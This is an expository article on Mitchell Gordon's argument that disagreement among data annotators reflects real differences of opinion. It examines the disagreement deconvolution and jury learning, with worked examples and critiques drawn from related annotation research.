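# Mitchell Gordon's argument that annotator disagreement is signal rather than noise

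## What majority voting removes, and what Gordon claims about it

Mitchell Gordon is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies disagreement among the people who label data for machine learning. Gordon argues that much of this disagreement reflects settled opinions, and that the usual practice of keeping only the majority's label discards dissenting views. Gordon also argues that developers should choose openly whose judgments a model will follow. Gordon developed the argument while working on software that detects abusive comments, and has since applied it to training language models.

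Gordon criticises a practice in supervised learning, in which a program learns to label new examples from examples that people have already labelled. *Learning from Disagreement* (2021), a survey of the field by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, describes the usual ways of getting such labels. One expert can label everything, which builds that expert's biases into the data. Two or three experts can label each item, and someone then resolves their disagreements. Or a project can pay a crowd of non-experts small sums per item, which is faster and far cheaper. Each method normally ends with one label per item. When several annotators (the people who do the labelling) have voted, the most common answer becomes the label. Researchers call this aggregated label the "ground truth" or "gold label", and use it both to train the model and to grade it.

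That second use makes the loss hard to see. In an invented example, with a cleaner split than real groups would show, ten annotators read a comment. The seven in group A call it harmless and the three in group B call it toxic, so the majority label is "harmless". If every comment in a test set splits people this way, a model that has learned the majority labels perfectly scores 100% against them but 0% against group B's labels. It agrees with 70% of all the individual judgments, but a developer who has only the aggregated file cannot calculate that figure because the file leaves out the dissenting votes.

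Training on all ten votes is not enough, as Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning*, because training minimizes a model's average error and the largest group contributes most to that average. Suppose the model outputs a probability q that the comment is toxic. Under cross-entropy, the standard penalty for such outputs, its average loss on the ten votes is −(0.7 log(1 − q) + 0.3 log q), which is smallest at q = 0.3. That is exactly right as an estimate of opinion. But a platform must either remove the comment or leave it up, and with the usual cut-off at 0.5 it leaves the comment up every time, so group B still scores 0%.

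The majority label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. Gordon told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the project began with a simulation in which "something like 40%" of the ground-truth labels in a popular toxicity dataset would have flipped if different randomly chosen annotators had labelled it. If 30% of a large population would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will have a toxic majority about 16% of the time, and two such panels will disagree about 27% of the time. For 40% of labels to flip across a whole dataset, people would have to be split almost evenly on most of its comments, so the figure Gordon recalled either describes an unusually contested set of items or is rough.

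### Gordon's position in four claims

Gordon's doctoral thesis at Stanford, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (2023), was on this problem. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science lists Gordon as an assistant professor. Gordon's web page has also listed a post on the technical staff of OpenAI, and Gordon's tutorial slides from December 2025 give both affiliations.

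Majority voting takes annotators who disagree and "collapses their labels into an aggregate pseudo-human", according to the thesis abstract. This phrase, which recurs throughout the work, describes a composite annotator who always sides with the majority and need not resemble anyone who took part. The composite can differ from every real annotator. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), cite a study in which 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. Whether this is a defect depends on the task. When there is a fact to get right, such as whether an image shows a tumour, the composite may well be more accurate than any of the radiologists, which is why people aggregate labels. Gordon's complaint has force when there is no such fact. In the interview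 with VentureBeat, Gordon gave the example of a parenting forum, where non-parents may be the wrong people to decide which topics are acceptable.

Gordon restates this point in his part of *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), where he says that every dataset "already has an implicit jury". By "jury" he means a chosen mix of annotators whose predicted labels decide what a model outputs. The implicit jury is whoever happened to label the data.

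The argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Much of the disagreement among annotators is not random error.
2. A model can predict it from who the annotator is.
3. It reflects values that differ between groups of people.
4. Developers should therefore choose openly whose judgments a model follows.

The first three of these claims are empirical, and the last is a recommendation that does not follow from them alone. Someone could accept all the facts and still think that one person, one vote is the fairest rule for a contested comment. Gordon can reply that this too is a choice about whose judgment prevails, and that a developer who makes it ought to say so. Gordon and colleagues concede that the decision is easy for anyone who always aims to satisfy the largest number of annotators, but they argue that this often is not, or should not be, the aim. The recommendation does not depend entirely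 on a clash of values, because expertise can also be a reason to give some annotators more weight. When doctors disagree over a scan, for example, a hospital may want to favor those with a particular training.

Gordon and colleagues cite a misinformation task in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they judged. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, though unclear instructions might be a better one. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a hate speech study in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. The researchers who ran the study concluded that the task needed a clearer definition. Gordon and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is probably irreducible, because people disagree about where harassment begins and no wording will settle that. The study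 doesn't show which conclusion is right, because it tested only one definition.

Gordon treats only some disagreement as signal, although the tutorial slides include the slogan "variation is signal, not noise". The 2021 paper attributes some disagreement to misunderstandings, errors and even "a momentary change of heart", and its method, the disagreement deconvolution, is meant to remove that part before counting anyone as a dissenter. Gordon and colleagues also accept majority voting where nearly everyone agrees, as on whether a picture contains a cat.

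### From error to perspective

The view Gordon opposes has a respectable history in statistics. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for recovering correct labels from observers who make mistakes. They assumed that each item has one true label, which nobody sees directly, and that each annotator has characteristic error rates. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator errs. It then re-estimates the labels by weighting the votes according to those error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

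This is a sensible way to tell careful workers from careless ones, but it has a perverse result when a difference of opinion is lasting, because group B's votes count for less as it dissents more consistently. Suppose a member of group B answers "toxic" for 95% of the comments that the majority calls toxic and for 80% of those it calls harmless. A "toxic" vote from this person then multiplies the odds that a comment is truly toxic by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so it has little effect. Uma and colleagues make the general point that systematic disagreement casts doubt on the assumption behind all such methods, that each item has a single true label.

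Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked that assumption in 2015. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, among them that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad. The slogan about signal and noise goes back to them. Much of the supporting evidence came from tasks unrelated to politics. Uma and colleagues report that in 2014 Barbara Plank and co-workers found annotators systematically disagreeing about parts of speech, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is an adjective or a noun. Experts disagreed in the same way as amateurs, and increasingly detailed guidelines did not remove the hard cases. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reported inherent disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another. Plank later proposed the name "human label variation", which *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) credits with recasting disagreement as genuine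 signal.

This literature only partly supports Gordon's argument. It backs the claim that disagreement is often more than random error, but two people can interpret "stone lion" differently without holding different values. Genuine ambiguity can also account for only a small share of disagreement. In Phrase Detectives, a large corpus that records what pronouns and similar phrases refer to, 64.3% of items drew some disagreement, and Uma and colleagues report that ambiguity explained only 12.6% of those cases.

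The closest thing to a school of thought around these ideas is perspectivism, the view that datasets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgments where no single answer is correct. Cabitza and colleagues, who set out its programme, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect and consider many judgments for each item but may still combine them into one label, usually by some kind of vote. Strong perspectivists keep every judgment through training and testing. A crowdsourcing project that gathers ten opinions on each item and takes a careful majority could therefore count as weakly perspectivist, even though Gordon objects to taking the majority. Gordon's own methods belong to the strong form, where Cabitza and colleagues list them.

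They also extend the case to medicine, where one might expect a single right answer. One study they cite found disagreement of over 50% in identifying Parkinson's disease, and structured discussion among the raters did not fully resolve it. Their worry here, which differs from Gordon's, is that on hard cases most raters can be wrong and the real experts can be a minority, so a majority vote would discard the correct answer. They acknowledge that using many raters is expensive, that standard learning methods are built for one label per item, and that without a unique ground truth it is harder to check whether a model works. One problem they leave open is how to separate subjectivity from error, and whether that is always possible.

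### How many disagree, and who

Researchers can preserve disagreement in two main ways. One is to use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer instead of only the winning answer. The invented comment would then be labeled 70% harmless and 30% toxic. The other is to model each annotator separately. Davani and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network that uses one shared representation of the text and predicts each annotator's labels as a separate task.

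Soft labels have a mixed record. Uma and colleagues compared many training methods on the same language and image datasets. When high-quality annotators had supplied many judgments for each item, training on soft labels beat training on gold labels, even when the test used gold labels. When the judgments were fewer or of lower quality, a combination of gold and soft labels generally did best on tests with gold labels. An earlier comparison by Jamison and Gurevych had found no advantage for soft labels. Uma and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods depended on how they were scored. They conclude that the field needs to agree on how to evaluate models even if it gives up the idea of a gold standard.

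Gordon objects to soft labels for a different reason, which would hold even if they always improved accuracy. Two comments could each have a soft label of 30% toxic, but on one the three dissenters are the only annotators from group B, while on the other they have nothing in common. A moderator who runs a forum for group B would want to treat these comments differently. Gordon and colleagues write that, for someone who has to act on a disagreement, the number of dissenters is rarely the whole question and what matters is "who disagrees and why".

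Annotator-level models, which predate Gordon's work, keep that information. According to the 2022 paper, earlier models of this type gave better estimates of uncertainty and better predictions of the majority vote itself. The paper introduces jury learning, which uses the individual predictions to let a developer specify which annotators decide the output, and in what proportions. Knowing the individual annotator improved the model's predictions far more than knowing the annotator's group alone, which suggests that "who the annotator is" means more than group membership.

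Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards Gordon's emphasis on identity, though not all the results favour it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attempts to make AI systems serve people with different values, recommends that developers first record which people differ, over what and how confidently, and only then choose how a system should respond. It regards such methods as most valuable when disagreement has structure. If different people dissent at random, recording who they are adds no useful information.

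*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement in the human ratings used to train language models, measuring how far each reduced toxicity relative to a control model. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, picking one rater's answer at random by 0.146, and keeping only the items on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Majority vote did hardly better than the random pick, while averaging came close to the best result. Because an average doesn't record who gave which rating, the experiment is good evidence against majority voting but not evidence for tracking individual raters.

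Models of individual annotators may also serve dissenters badly. A model has little evidence for predicting an annotator who has labelled few items or who labels them unlike anyone else. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines whether existing methods predict such people poorly enough to count as a form of unequal treatment. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a hate speech study that, like Gordon, questions the majority label, tested a per-annotator approach on the contested boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. The approach widened the gap in agreement that it was meant to close.

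## Separating settled opinion from labelling error

Methods that preserve dissent have to work from the labels people gave, where an annotator who pressed the wrong button looks the same as one who disagrees. To tell them apart, Gordon and colleagues' disagreement deconvolution uses the old survey-research idea of asking the same person the same question twice.

An annotator who calls a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Tuesday has departed from their usual answer at least once. That usual answer, called the primary label, is the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The flip probability, p_flip, is the chance that an observed label differs from the primary label.

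### From repeated answers to a corrected split

Take a question with two possible labels, and assume that each answer flips independently of the last. An annotator contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers has flipped, so the rate of self-contradiction, r, equals 2 × p_flip × (1 − p_flip). Solving for the flip probability gives:

p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Annotators who answer by tossing a coin contradict themselves half the time. The formula then gives a flip probability of 0.5, and they have no primary label to recover.

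Ideally a researcher would estimate this for every annotator on every item, but that would require asking each annotator the same question many times, and most datasets contain few such repeats. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool items on which annotators disagreed to a similar degree. Their main example is a toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, with 1.8 million comments and four to ten annotators on each. It includes 100,696 repeated judgments, which they sorted into 20 bands by how the votes split.

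The next step corrects the split itself. Let p be the observed share of annotators who chose a label, and s the share for whom it is the primary label. The observed share contains supporters who did not flip and opponents who did, so p = s(1 − p_flip) + (1 − s)p_flip. Rearranging gives:

s = (p − p_flip) / (1 − 2 × p_flip)

Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic. In the band that covers such comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p_flip about 0.176. The corrected toxic share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), so the 60/40 split becomes about 65/35. Gordon and colleagues report 54% and 28% because they set aside 18% of the labels as non-primary. They discard that 18% when they build the new test set, which leaves the same 65/35 split. They then draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each one. On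 this comment, a classifier that correctly predicts the majority label would agree with only 65% of annotators.

The correction always moves a split towards the majority. If the minority's share is smaller than the flip probability, the method sets it to zero. It therefore removes a lone dissenter among ten whenever the flip probability for such items is above 10%, however firmly that person holds the view. On those items the deconvolution gives the same result as a majority vote.

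In many datasets, no annotator answers the same question twice. For these, Gordon and colleagues estimate the flip probability with singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorisation that recommender systems use to predict what a customer will like. The labels are arranged in a table of annotators against items, and SVD finds a few patterns that account for most of the entries and predicts each entry from them. The share of wrong predictions is the estimate. It is rough, averaging 0.163 on the Jigsaw comments, against 0.122 from repeated answers, and 0.226 against 0.054 on a dataset of adult web pages. It is also biased against some of the dissent that the method is meant to protect. As Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, SVD is poor at predicting a view that one person holds consistently but no group shares, so it tends to count such a view as error.

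### How far the scores fall

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an "oracle", a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label and so scores perfectly against aggregated labels. They also scored it against individual labels, before and after the correction.

| Task | Measure | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels | Source of flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | Repeated answers |
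| News credibility | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | SVD |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated answers |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | SVD |
| Image classes | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | SVD |

ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most toxicity classifiers give each comment a score, and a developer picks the cut-off above which a comment counts as toxic. The curve plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

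Gordon's argument predicts the contrast between the social tasks and word senses. The credibility figure is the least certain, since it rests on 26 workers judging 50 articles and on a large correction from SVD. Hardly anyone has a settled minority opinion about whether a small photograph shows a cat or a truck, yet the oracle still disagrees with about 9% of the corrected image labels. Some of the disagreement that remains after correction must therefore come from misperception or ambiguity, which may affect the social tasks too. Part of the cause may be that the formula for more than two labels assumes mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers. Real mistakes cluster on similar-looking categories, such as tigers and cheetahs.

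The oracle's score is the highest possible accuracy. If 35% of annotators disagree with the majority, no single decision can agree with more than 65% of annotators. That limit comes from the labels, so the much stronger models built since 2021 do not raise it, though asking a different question or using different annotators might.

Gordon and colleagues also treat the toxicity score as a ceiling, which overstates the case. The oracle answers only yes or no, and for such a classifier ROC AUC is the average of the share of toxic judgments it catches (49.4%) and the share of harmless ones it gets right (which must then be about 97.4%). Toxic judgments are rare in this dataset, so a classifier that also flagged comments that only a third of people call toxic would catch many more of them while lowering the other rate only slightly, and would score above the oracle's 0.734. One real model that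 Gordon and colleagues tested caught 49.9% of toxic judgments, slightly more than the oracle. The published figures also imply that the oracle agrees with roughly nine in ten individual judgments overall, because most comments are plainly harmless, even though it overrules about half of the judgments that a comment is toxic.

The paper's abstract reports a correction "from .95 to .73", but these figures describe two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published model's score against aggregated labels, and the 0.73 is the oracle's score against corrected ones. The one real model that Gordon and colleagues tested both ways fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Even these two figures may not be comparable, because the 0.973 must come from graded scores and the paper does not state whether the 0.726 does too. A yes-or-no classifier with this model's hit rate could not exceed about 0.91. The model's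 recall, the share of toxic judgments it catches at a fixed cut-off, is not affected by this uncertainty. It fell from 82.7% to 49.9%, while precision, the share of its flags that the labels support, barely changed.

Gordon and his coauthors tested the method on 2,662 cases, across 577 comments, in which one annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label, then kept only one randomly chosen answer per person and applied the deconvolution. This moved the scores towards those the primary labels would have given, but closed only 27.4% of the gap in accuracy and 35.5% of the gap in ROC AUC. The estimated flip probability was more accurate, at 0.112 against an observed 0.101.

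### Stable labels that are not opinions

Repeated answers can show that a label was not a slip, but that isn't enough for Gordon's argument, because a person can be consistent for reasons unrelated to their values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) gives the example of two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. That annotator will mark "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive every time. The deconvolution would record a settled opinion, even though the label contradicts the annotator's own standard.

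Vague instructions also cause steady disagreement, because two people can read the question differently and each stick to their own reading. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset builders should decide in advance what a dataset is for. Descriptive annotation collects people's own views, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation requires them to apply one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. Under the prescriptive approach, disagreement is a fault, caused by annotators misapplying the guidelines or by the guidelines being inadequate.

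They tested the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, the prescriptive group applied detailed guidelines, and the control group received the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. The descriptive and control groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on.

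As in the hate speech study that Gordon and colleagues cite, a short definition does little here to reduce disagreement, but detailed rules remove most of it. "Irreducible" is therefore too strong a word for disagreement about whether a post breaks a stated rule. But the 20 people with the guidelines had learned to apply someone else's view of hate, rather than coming to share one themselves. The control group's pattern also suggests that people with thin instructions fill the gaps with their own opinions, which is roughly what Gordon supposes. How to treat disagreement depends on what the labels are meant to predict. A platform that wants software to enforce its written policy should treat disagreement as a reason to improve the policy or the training, not as dissent. If it wants to know how its users will receive a decision, it needs their own views, which prescriptive labels would hide.

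Some labels are simply wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had five crowdworkers check flagged examples. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. One picture labelled as a lobster shows a crab. They found that most of these errors were systematic. Asking the same annotator twice does not expose a systematic error, because someone who mistakes crabs for lobsters will answer "lobster" both times.

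An error rate of 3.3% is small beside the 20% or more of labels that differ from the oracle's on credibility and adult content. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because published labels have often already been checked or voted on in ways that remove individual mistakes. The checkers' results also show that errors become harder to define as a task becomes more subjective. In the IMDB film reviews, which are labelled positive or negative, 725 labels counted as errors because fewer than three of the five checkers agreed with them. For 552 of those, no alternative won a majority either.

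### Asking annotators for their reasons

A more direct way to separate error from variation is to have people explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and to give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, including their own, without being told who had written which. They upheld 88.6% of their own. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected every explanation they had given for it, which reduced 878 distinct labels to 749. That still left an average of 1.5 labels per item, so much of the variation remained after annotators had reconsidered their reasons. Some annotators may have rejected their own explanations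 because their colleagues' reasons, which they read first, persuaded them. It is also unclear whether the procedure would work for toxicity, where an explanation such as "I find this insulting" is hard for anyone to call invalid, including the person who wrote it.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments with a statistical model that separates the effects of item difficulty, annotators' stable habits and momentary lapses. When they defined error as departure from the consensus, differences between items mattered more than differences between annotators. When they defined it as a label whose explanation the annotator later rejected, almost all the variation was between annotators. They treat this as evidence, though not proof, that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one. Annotators who agree may share a shortcut or the same training, and a split between two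 camps may separate experts from novices. With only four annotators, the second result could also mean that some of them judged their own work more harshly.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) raises a problem for the flip probability. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 items from four language tasks, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answer only 74.2% of the time. On offensive language, they agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. Under Gordon's model, two people with the same primary label would disagree 25.6% of the time through flips alone, and the observed rate was 31.7%. A rough calculation from these averages, (0.317 − 0.256) / (1 − 0.512), suggests that only about one pair in eight held different primary labels. For the 60/40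 comment in the Jigsaw data, the equivalent figure is nearly one pair in two.

The study is small, and averaging over items hides some sharply divisive items. But it shows how much the estimate of settled dissent depends on the measured rate of self-contradiction, and that rate depends on timing. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that people become less consistent as the gap between answers grows. If annotators still remember their first answer, they will repeat it, and the deconvolution will count some unstable answers as settled opinions. Comparing agreement within and between people did not separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, though Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped it would, and the two researchers who tried to sort the items by hand often disagreed.

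Other recent work looks for error without repeated questions. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators and treats departures from a person's own group as probable noise. Models trained on the cleaned labels predicted opinion better for politeness, but showed no significant gain for offensiveness, where disagreement did not follow the demographic groups tested. Treating departures as noise also makes someone who disagrees with their own group look like a careless worker. *VariErr NLI* avoids this by having annotators judge their own labels, which requires paying them for a second round of work.

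None of these refinements would settle whose opinion should count. The deconvolution gives every annotator equal weight, which Gordon and colleagues call "a one-person-one-vote strategy that will disadvantage minority populations". They also warn that the easiest way to raise a corrected score is to please the largest group. The method makes minority disagreement visible, since a developer can no longer report a perfect score while a third of annotators consistently disagree, but it gives those annotators no influence over the decision unless someone changes the weights.

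## Choosing whose labels decide

Jury learning lets a developer change those weights, and try a different mix of people without paying anyone to label the data again.

### From a comment to a verdict

Gordon and colleagues borrow from recommender systems to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. Recommender systems can usually use an item's existing ratings, but a new comment has none, so the model has to work from the comment's text. It represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups as lists of numbers called embeddings. The comment's embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. The group embeddings combine evidence from all of a group's members, which helps when one person has rated few comments, and the annotator's embedding represents how that person differs from their groups. A network then learns how the three embeddings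 interact, for example how a certain kind of annotator reacts to a certain kind of insult, and predicts a single rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

The developer fills twelve seats, the usual size of an American jury. The developer can reserve a seat for someone with one characteristic or several, such as a Black LGBTQ+ woman, or for a particular annotator. Seat assignments can also depend on the topic. In one example from the paper, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women whenever a tweet mentions #MeToo.

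The system draws 100 random juries that fit the specification and averages the twelve predicted ratings in each. The verdict is the median of those 100 averages. Taking the median limits the harm from a few badly modelled annotators, though not from an error that affects most of them. The developer also sees how the juries split, for example that 85% of them found the comment toxic.

The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, one that reverses the verdict with the fewest changes to the seats. In an invented example with 12 seats, the model predicts a rating of 1.5 from everyone in group A and 0.8 from everyone in group B, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. With three seats for group A, the average is (3 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.8) / 12 = 0.975, and the comment stays up. Moving one more seat to group A raises the average to (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.8) / 12 = 1.033, and the comment comes down.

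The system finds that seat by minimising Σ(pₖ − pₖ*)², where pₖ is the number of seats group k has now and pₖ* is the number it would have. The new seat counts must still add up to twelve and must flip the verdict. In the example the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, because one group gains a seat and the other loses one. Because the differences are squared, taking one seat from each of two groups adds less to the sum than taking two from the same group, so with many groups the search tends to choose small changes spread widely.

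In this example four people overrule eight, because averaging takes account of how strongly jurors feel, and group A's ratings are further above the line than group B's are below it. When jurors give yes-or-no labels, Gordon and colleagues use a majority vote instead, and group A would need seven seats to remove the comment. A developer therefore has to choose how to combine the jurors' answers as well as who the jurors are.

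### How well it predicts people

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 annotators. Five people rated each comment, and most annotators rated about 20. When the ratings are reduced to toxic or not toxic, two annotators who saw the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

The test used 5,000 comments that were new to the model. Gordon and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual rating. A standard model, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90 points on the five-point scale. Adding the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. The standard model did worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12 against 0.87 for White annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60, narrowing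 the gap from 0.25 points to 0.05.

Predictions of a panel's mean rating were more accurate than predictions of individual ratings, because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. On 550 panels of ten annotators, jury learning's predictions of the mean were off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

It is less clear what the model learns about each person. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work on the same dataset in which shifting a standard model's scores up or down for each annotator made it far more accurate. Some of the accuracy gained from knowing who the annotator is may therefore come from learning that some people rate everything more harshly than others. That could reflect a real difference in tolerance, or only a different way of using a five-point scale. To the extent that jurors differ only in how harshly they rate, choosing a stricter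 jury does much the same as lowering the cut-off on an ordinary classifier.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model and compared it with other methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. Only 40% of the annotators overlapped between the training and test sets for that data, compared with at least 85% for the other four datasets. The low overlap probably explains part of the drop, because the model has no information about a new annotator except their groups. This matters less in normal use, where every juror comes from the training data.

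Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to fill twelve jury seats for an imaginary platform. They excluded two moderators who had misunderstood the "Other" category and analysed the remaining 16 juries. The dataset's implicit jury was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or fairness, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments attacked.

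On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to be on more divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on these, compared with 37.2% on the rest. But the juries' verdicts also came from a different, more accurate model, so some decisions would probably have changed even if the seats had matched the dataset's mix of annotators. Without that control, nobody can tell how much the moderators' choices mattered. The 13.6% figure also doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

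### Groups or individuals

The moderators filled their seats by race, gender and political affiliation. If the aim is to include different opinions, this works only to the extent that those categories predict how people judge comments. In Gordon's own results their role was modest, with group information accounting for 0.09 points of the 0.29-point improvement and individual identity for the other 0.20.

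That split depends on the order in which the features were added. Someone's identity determines their groups, so a model with enough of that person's ratings could learn whatever it would have learned from the groups. If Gordon and colleagues had added identity first, groups might have contributed less than 0.09, or nothing. They did not test identity alone, but Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) did in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using the same dataset and a model that takes a written description of each annotator as input.

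| Information given to the model | Error, Gordon and colleagues | Error, Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Comment and identity | Not tested | 0.92 |
| Comment, demographics and identity | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | Not tested | 0.69 |

The two studies' results are consistent on demographics but conflict on identity. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model makes poor use of an ID number, which has no meaning as text. Gordon's design instead learns a separate embedding for each person. The survey by Fleisig and colleagues asked about experiences and opinions, such as whether toxic posts are a problem. Three facts about an annotator (race, opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and which social media they used) were enough to match the 0.79 achieved with the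 full set of demographics. Attitudes therefore seem to provide information that demographic categories miss.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added the features in the opposite order to Gordon. They took 5,002 annotators from the same dataset and started with a model that had a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and repeated this with random groups as a control. The real groups gave no significant improvement over either the individual model or the random groups. For women, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight here) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real ones and 62.41 with random ones. The study tested one attribute at a time, so it could have missed effects that appear only when attributes are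 combined. Groups could also still have different opinions on average, because the study shows only that group information adds little to a model that already includes individuals.

A stricter test is whether demographics help predict the ratings of annotators the model has never seen. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, conversational safety and sentiment. When the model predicted how annotators from its training data would rate new texts, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. An ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID alone. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement. Nearly all the earlier improvement was for annotators whose combination of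 attributes was unique in the test data, so the model had been using those attributes to identify individuals.

This weakens the case for groups. Gordon's group features include race, gender, age, education, politics, parenthood and religion, which together may uniquely identify many annotators, so even the 0.09 could partly come from recognising individuals. The finding also limits what a seat can represent. A seat labelled "Black woman" goes to one of the Black women who labelled this dataset, and their ratings may be a poor guide to how Black women on a particular platform would rate the same content. The problem is worst for small groups. Only 23 people in the 2023 sample identified as non-binary, so a moderator who gives non-binary jurors many more seats is relying repeatedly on a few people's ratings.

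Small group differences can still matter to a jury because its verdict is an average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text, across three datasets. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. Group membership then explains only about 2% of the variation between people. But the average of twelve people from one group has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29 points, so the difference between groups is about as large as the chance variation between juries. Replacing all twelve jurors with members of the other group could therefore change the verdict on a borderline comment, though replacing one would shift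 the expected average by only 0.025 points.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to reason about an annotator's demographics. The mean squared error on each text's average label fell from 0.120 to 0.075, but balanced accuracy on individual labels also fell, from 58.3% to 56.5%. Part of the gain came from better estimates of what people in general would think, so it does not all reflect group differences.

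An annotator's group should matter most when a comment is about that group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others did. Fleisig and colleagues designed their system for such cases. It predicts which group a comment targets, then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to that group. Adding demographics and survey answers to the text reduced the error on the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. But the error for individual members of targeted groups fell by 18%, compared with 22% for annotators in general, so the added information was no more helpful for targeted groups. This may be because those groups were often small and gave the model less to learn from.

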